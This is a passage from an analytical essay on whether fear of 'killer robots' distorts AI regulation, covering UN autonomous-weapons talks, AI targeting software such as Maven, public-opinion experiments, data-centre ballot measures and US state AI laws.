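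On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for AI killer robots, with a deadline of 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to making the rules binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

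Targeting software works differently. It might search drone footage for enemy positions, estimate whether someone belongs to an armed group, or recommend a weapon, but a person decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two:

| | Autonomous weapon | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|
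| Stage of use | Carrying out the attack | Several stages, including drawing up lists of targets |
| Effect of a false identification | The weapon may attack at once | Harm follows if a person acts on the error |
| Main legal concern | Whether users can foresee and control the weapon's effects | Whether people rely too much on the software in their legal judgments |

A person's approval may offer little protection if they have no time to check the software's work. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, a form of overtrust that can turn the human into a "passive approver". Critics made a similar complaint about Lavender, a system that Israel allegedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants.

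### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used targeting software on a large scale in its war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a military platform that runs on technology from the company Palantir, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The military needed to check each target correctly, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a check, because many teams work in parallel and may have prepared some of the strikes long before.

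One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had both contributed, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

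Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. A planner working without AI could have relied on the same record. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* was not using AI when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies what military staff already do.

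If people made the final decision, as officials say they do with such systems, a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike. It might have helped to require staff to confirm that a record is recent before they approve a target, or to keep schools and hospitals on a list that the software checks automatically. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so developers don't build them.

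### Did the image of the killer robot cause the neglect?

Mei Ching Liu argues that the image of killer robots helped start the UN talks but now distorts and narrows the debate on military AI. In her view, observers who called Lavender an autonomous weapon misunderstood it, because it identified people but did not attack them. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) describes growing concern that the focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from other military AI that may be more influential and more widely used.

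Blanchard and Bruun agree that the international debate is mostly about autonomous weapons, but they describe several forums that deal with military AI more broadly, including a committee of the UN General Assembly and a series of international summits on responsible military AI. Targeting software therefore gets less attention than autonomous weapons, but some diplomats discuss it.

There are other explanations for the difference. The Geneva talks began about a decade before reports about Lavender made targeting software widely known. Autonomous weapons also raise a harder question about responsibility, because it may be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer for an unlawful killing. If a person approves each strike, governments can at least argue that existing law covers that person. And countries that rely on targeting software have reason to keep it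 off the agenda, regardless of how the public pictures military AI.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon also does not depend on physical form. Some experts count landmines, which contain no AI and do not look like robots, because a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. A treaty based on this definition would therefore fit the danger it is meant to address, as the local limits on armed police robots do, even if campaigners promoted it with pictures of menacing robots.

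Attention to autonomous weapons may also help governments regulate targeting software later. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that future work on this software build on what diplomats have learned about human oversight and accountability from the weapons talks. If governments follow that advice, the campaign against killer robots will have delayed rules on software less than its critics fear, and might have made those rules easier to write.

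### Why 13 years is slow

A machine that decides by itself to kill people should be among the most frightening. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% of people surveyed in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. A campaign against these weapons commissioned the poll, so the questions may have favoured its position, but other surveys have also found more opponents than supporters.

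The 13-year delay in agreeing rules on autonomous weapons suggests that dread does not reliably produce regulation. By contrast, Congress passed the Superfund law about two years after the protests at Love Canal began. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement that almost everyone else wants. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and it passed a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to three, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. However, the resolution only arranged further consultations.

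The delay is therefore weak evidence about how afraid people are, but better evidence about the third step of the chain, in which public demand changes the rules. Frightened residents can pressure an alderman who wants to be re-elected, but opponents of autonomous weapons have no such influence over the Russian government.

### Do people object to the robot or to its autonomy?

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Three uses involved lethal force and three did not. In each group, one AI advised people, one acted with human approval and one acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

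This supports the idea that people object mainly to machines that kill without human control. It may also explain why targeting software meets less resistance, since a human appears to remain in charge. However, the survey took place in January 2026, a month before the Minab strike, so it can't show whether the deaths there changed people's minds.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. This contradicts the chain's second step, in which perceived risk raises demand for restriction. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that some people see dangerous military AI as something their own country needs. For example, someone who fears Chinese or Russian robots might want more American ones. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a general willingness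 to use military force.

Opinions of autonomous weapons also depend on what people hear about them. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, defends an experiment in which some Americans read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in her critique *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), reports that without such information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% favoured them and the rest were unsure.

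Carpenter objects that Horowitz tested only information that favours the weapons, and that describing robots malfunctioning or killing civilians might have moved opinion the other way. Horowitz replies that earlier research, including Carpenter's, had already established that most people were opposed, so the open question was whether anything could weaken that opposition. Both points are fair, and both imply that opposition to autonomous weapons is not a fixed reaction to the idea of a robot. A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, compared concerns about accidents, responsibility and human dignity, and found that the risk of accidents was most strongly linked to Americans' attitudes. That risk depends on how well a weapon works, so a government could address the concern by testing the weapon.

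### Does science fiction make people more afraid?

Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, thinks the *Terminator* films have had a large influence. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him wondering whether people would fear such weapons if science fiction had not prepared them to.

Carpenter tested part of this idea in 2013. In a survey she describes on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, 500 Americans answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered the same question about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. It also didn't matter whether another question mentioned "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots". But with groups of 500, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of less than about six percentage points.

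Kevin Young and Carpenter later tested whether the phrase "killer robots" and science fiction films affect people's views on autonomous weapons, as they explain in Good Authority. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half were asked before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that robots from films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half were asked afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the views of the sample as a whole.

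People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just been asked about the films. The link between viewing and opposition could exist because people who worry about technology enjoy films about it. The effect of asking about the films first is better evidence that they influence opinion, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But this effect appeared only among the most devoted fans, who are a small part of the population. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

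These experiments show that a phrase or a reminder does little to change most people's opinions, but they can't rule out a slower influence from decades of films. Almost every American has probably seen a killer robot on a screen, so people who read "autonomous weapons" may have pictured the Terminator as readily as those who read "killer robots". To measure that influence, researchers would need a comparison group that had never encountered such stories, which would be very hard to find.

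The phrase may have had more influence on journalists. Carpenter thinks it affected media coverage, and people in the campaign told her this was its main purpose. Coverage matters for the claim of neglect because a newspaper that runs a story about killer robots has less room for one about outdated target lists, even if the phrase makes no one more afraid of the robots.

### Robot pictures in news about AI

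Journalists often illustrate articles about AI with pictures of robots, even when the articles are about software. Young and Carpenter mention that some news reports on the proposed weapons treaty used images of the Terminator. Such pictures could make AI in general seem more dangerous, or lead readers to worry about the wrong kind of AI.

No experiment seems to have tested this adequately. An adequate one would change only the picture in a news story, then measure both perceived threat and support for particular rules. Carpenter and Young changed words and the order of questions, not pictures. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. This was a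 survey, so it can't show whether the news caused either view or what effect the pictures had.

The closest evidence comes from Yogeeswaran and colleagues' experiment with films of an android or a humanoid. But those films were about robots, so a picture of an android beside an article on welfare software may affect readers differently, perhaps by confusing them about what the software is.

A useful experiment would show people the same article about military targeting software with a picture of a humanoid robot soldier, a picture of an officer at a screen, or no picture. Participants would then rate their support for a ban on armed robots and for stricter checks on targeting software. If robots distract people from software, the robot picture should raise support for the ban and lower support for the checks. If it raised support for both, robots would be drawing attention to software instead.

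### Data centres on the ballot

Most AI software runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. They have no face or limbs and never move, so reactions to them can show how people respond to something large and physical that doesn't resemble a living thing.

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

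The votes show that a machine can provoke strong opposition without looking like a person or animal, and that such opposition can change the law directly. They don't show that Americans everywhere oppose data centres to the same degree, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a company wants to build and residents have already organised against it.

Nearness and local harm explain opposition to data centres much better than likeness to a living thing does. A data centre can use a town's water and raise its electricity bills, while most of the people who use its AI live elsewhere. People make a similar complaint about delivery robots. The Annenberg survey also supports this explanation, since opposition to nearby data centres grew without any change in Americans' broader views of AI.

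Dislike of AI could still have added to the opposition. Someone who worries about chatbots or job losses has few chances to vote on either, and may vote against a data centre because it is the only part of the AI industry on the ballot. Comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or factories that use similar amounts of water and electricity would help to separate dislike of AI from concern about local effects. If residents rejected data centres much more often, local effects could not be the whole explanation.

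The votes also suggest another reason local rules so often concern physical things. A town controls its land and pavements, and a city council can decide what equipment its police buy, but neither has much power over how a company in another state trains an AI model. Local politicians may regulate delivery robots and data centres because they have the authority to, even if they consider software more dangerous. States and national governments can regulate both, so their laws are better evidence of whether lawmakers neglect software.

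### Laws on software and laws on robots

In *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation*, the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks bills across the United States, counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. That total doesn't separate software from robots. The following state laws from that year are some of the clearest examples of each:

| Subject | Laws enacted in 2025 |
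|---|---|
| Chatbots | California and New York on AI companions, Utah on mental health chatbots, Maine on telling customers that they are talking to a machine |
| Frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI) | California and New York on safety plans and reporting serious incidents |
| Robots and driverless vehicles | North Dakota on using a robot to stalk or harass someone, Texas on permits for driverless vehicles |

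The list includes six laws on software and two on machines with bodies. It is incomplete, and a full count could change the ratio, especially if it included earlier years, when many states passed laws on driverless cars. But six laws in one year are enough to refute the claim that lawmakers ignore software because they can't see it. The EU has gone further, since most of its AI Act applies to AI with or without a body, and the act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Even the FCC and China, which have singled out robots, had already targeted routers and chatbots.

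The number of laws is also a poor measure of how strict they are. Some robot laws, such as Pennsylvania's 2020 law on delivery robots, mainly allow companies to use the robots, so they are not evidence of fear. Some software laws require little more than telling users that they are talking to a machine. Someone who thinks software is the greater danger could agree that lawmakers have noticed it but argue that they have done too little.

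That argument is strongest for military software. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Maven in a European army. But the exemption also covers armed robots. Governments have been reluctant to restrict their own armed forces, whether or not the AI has a body.
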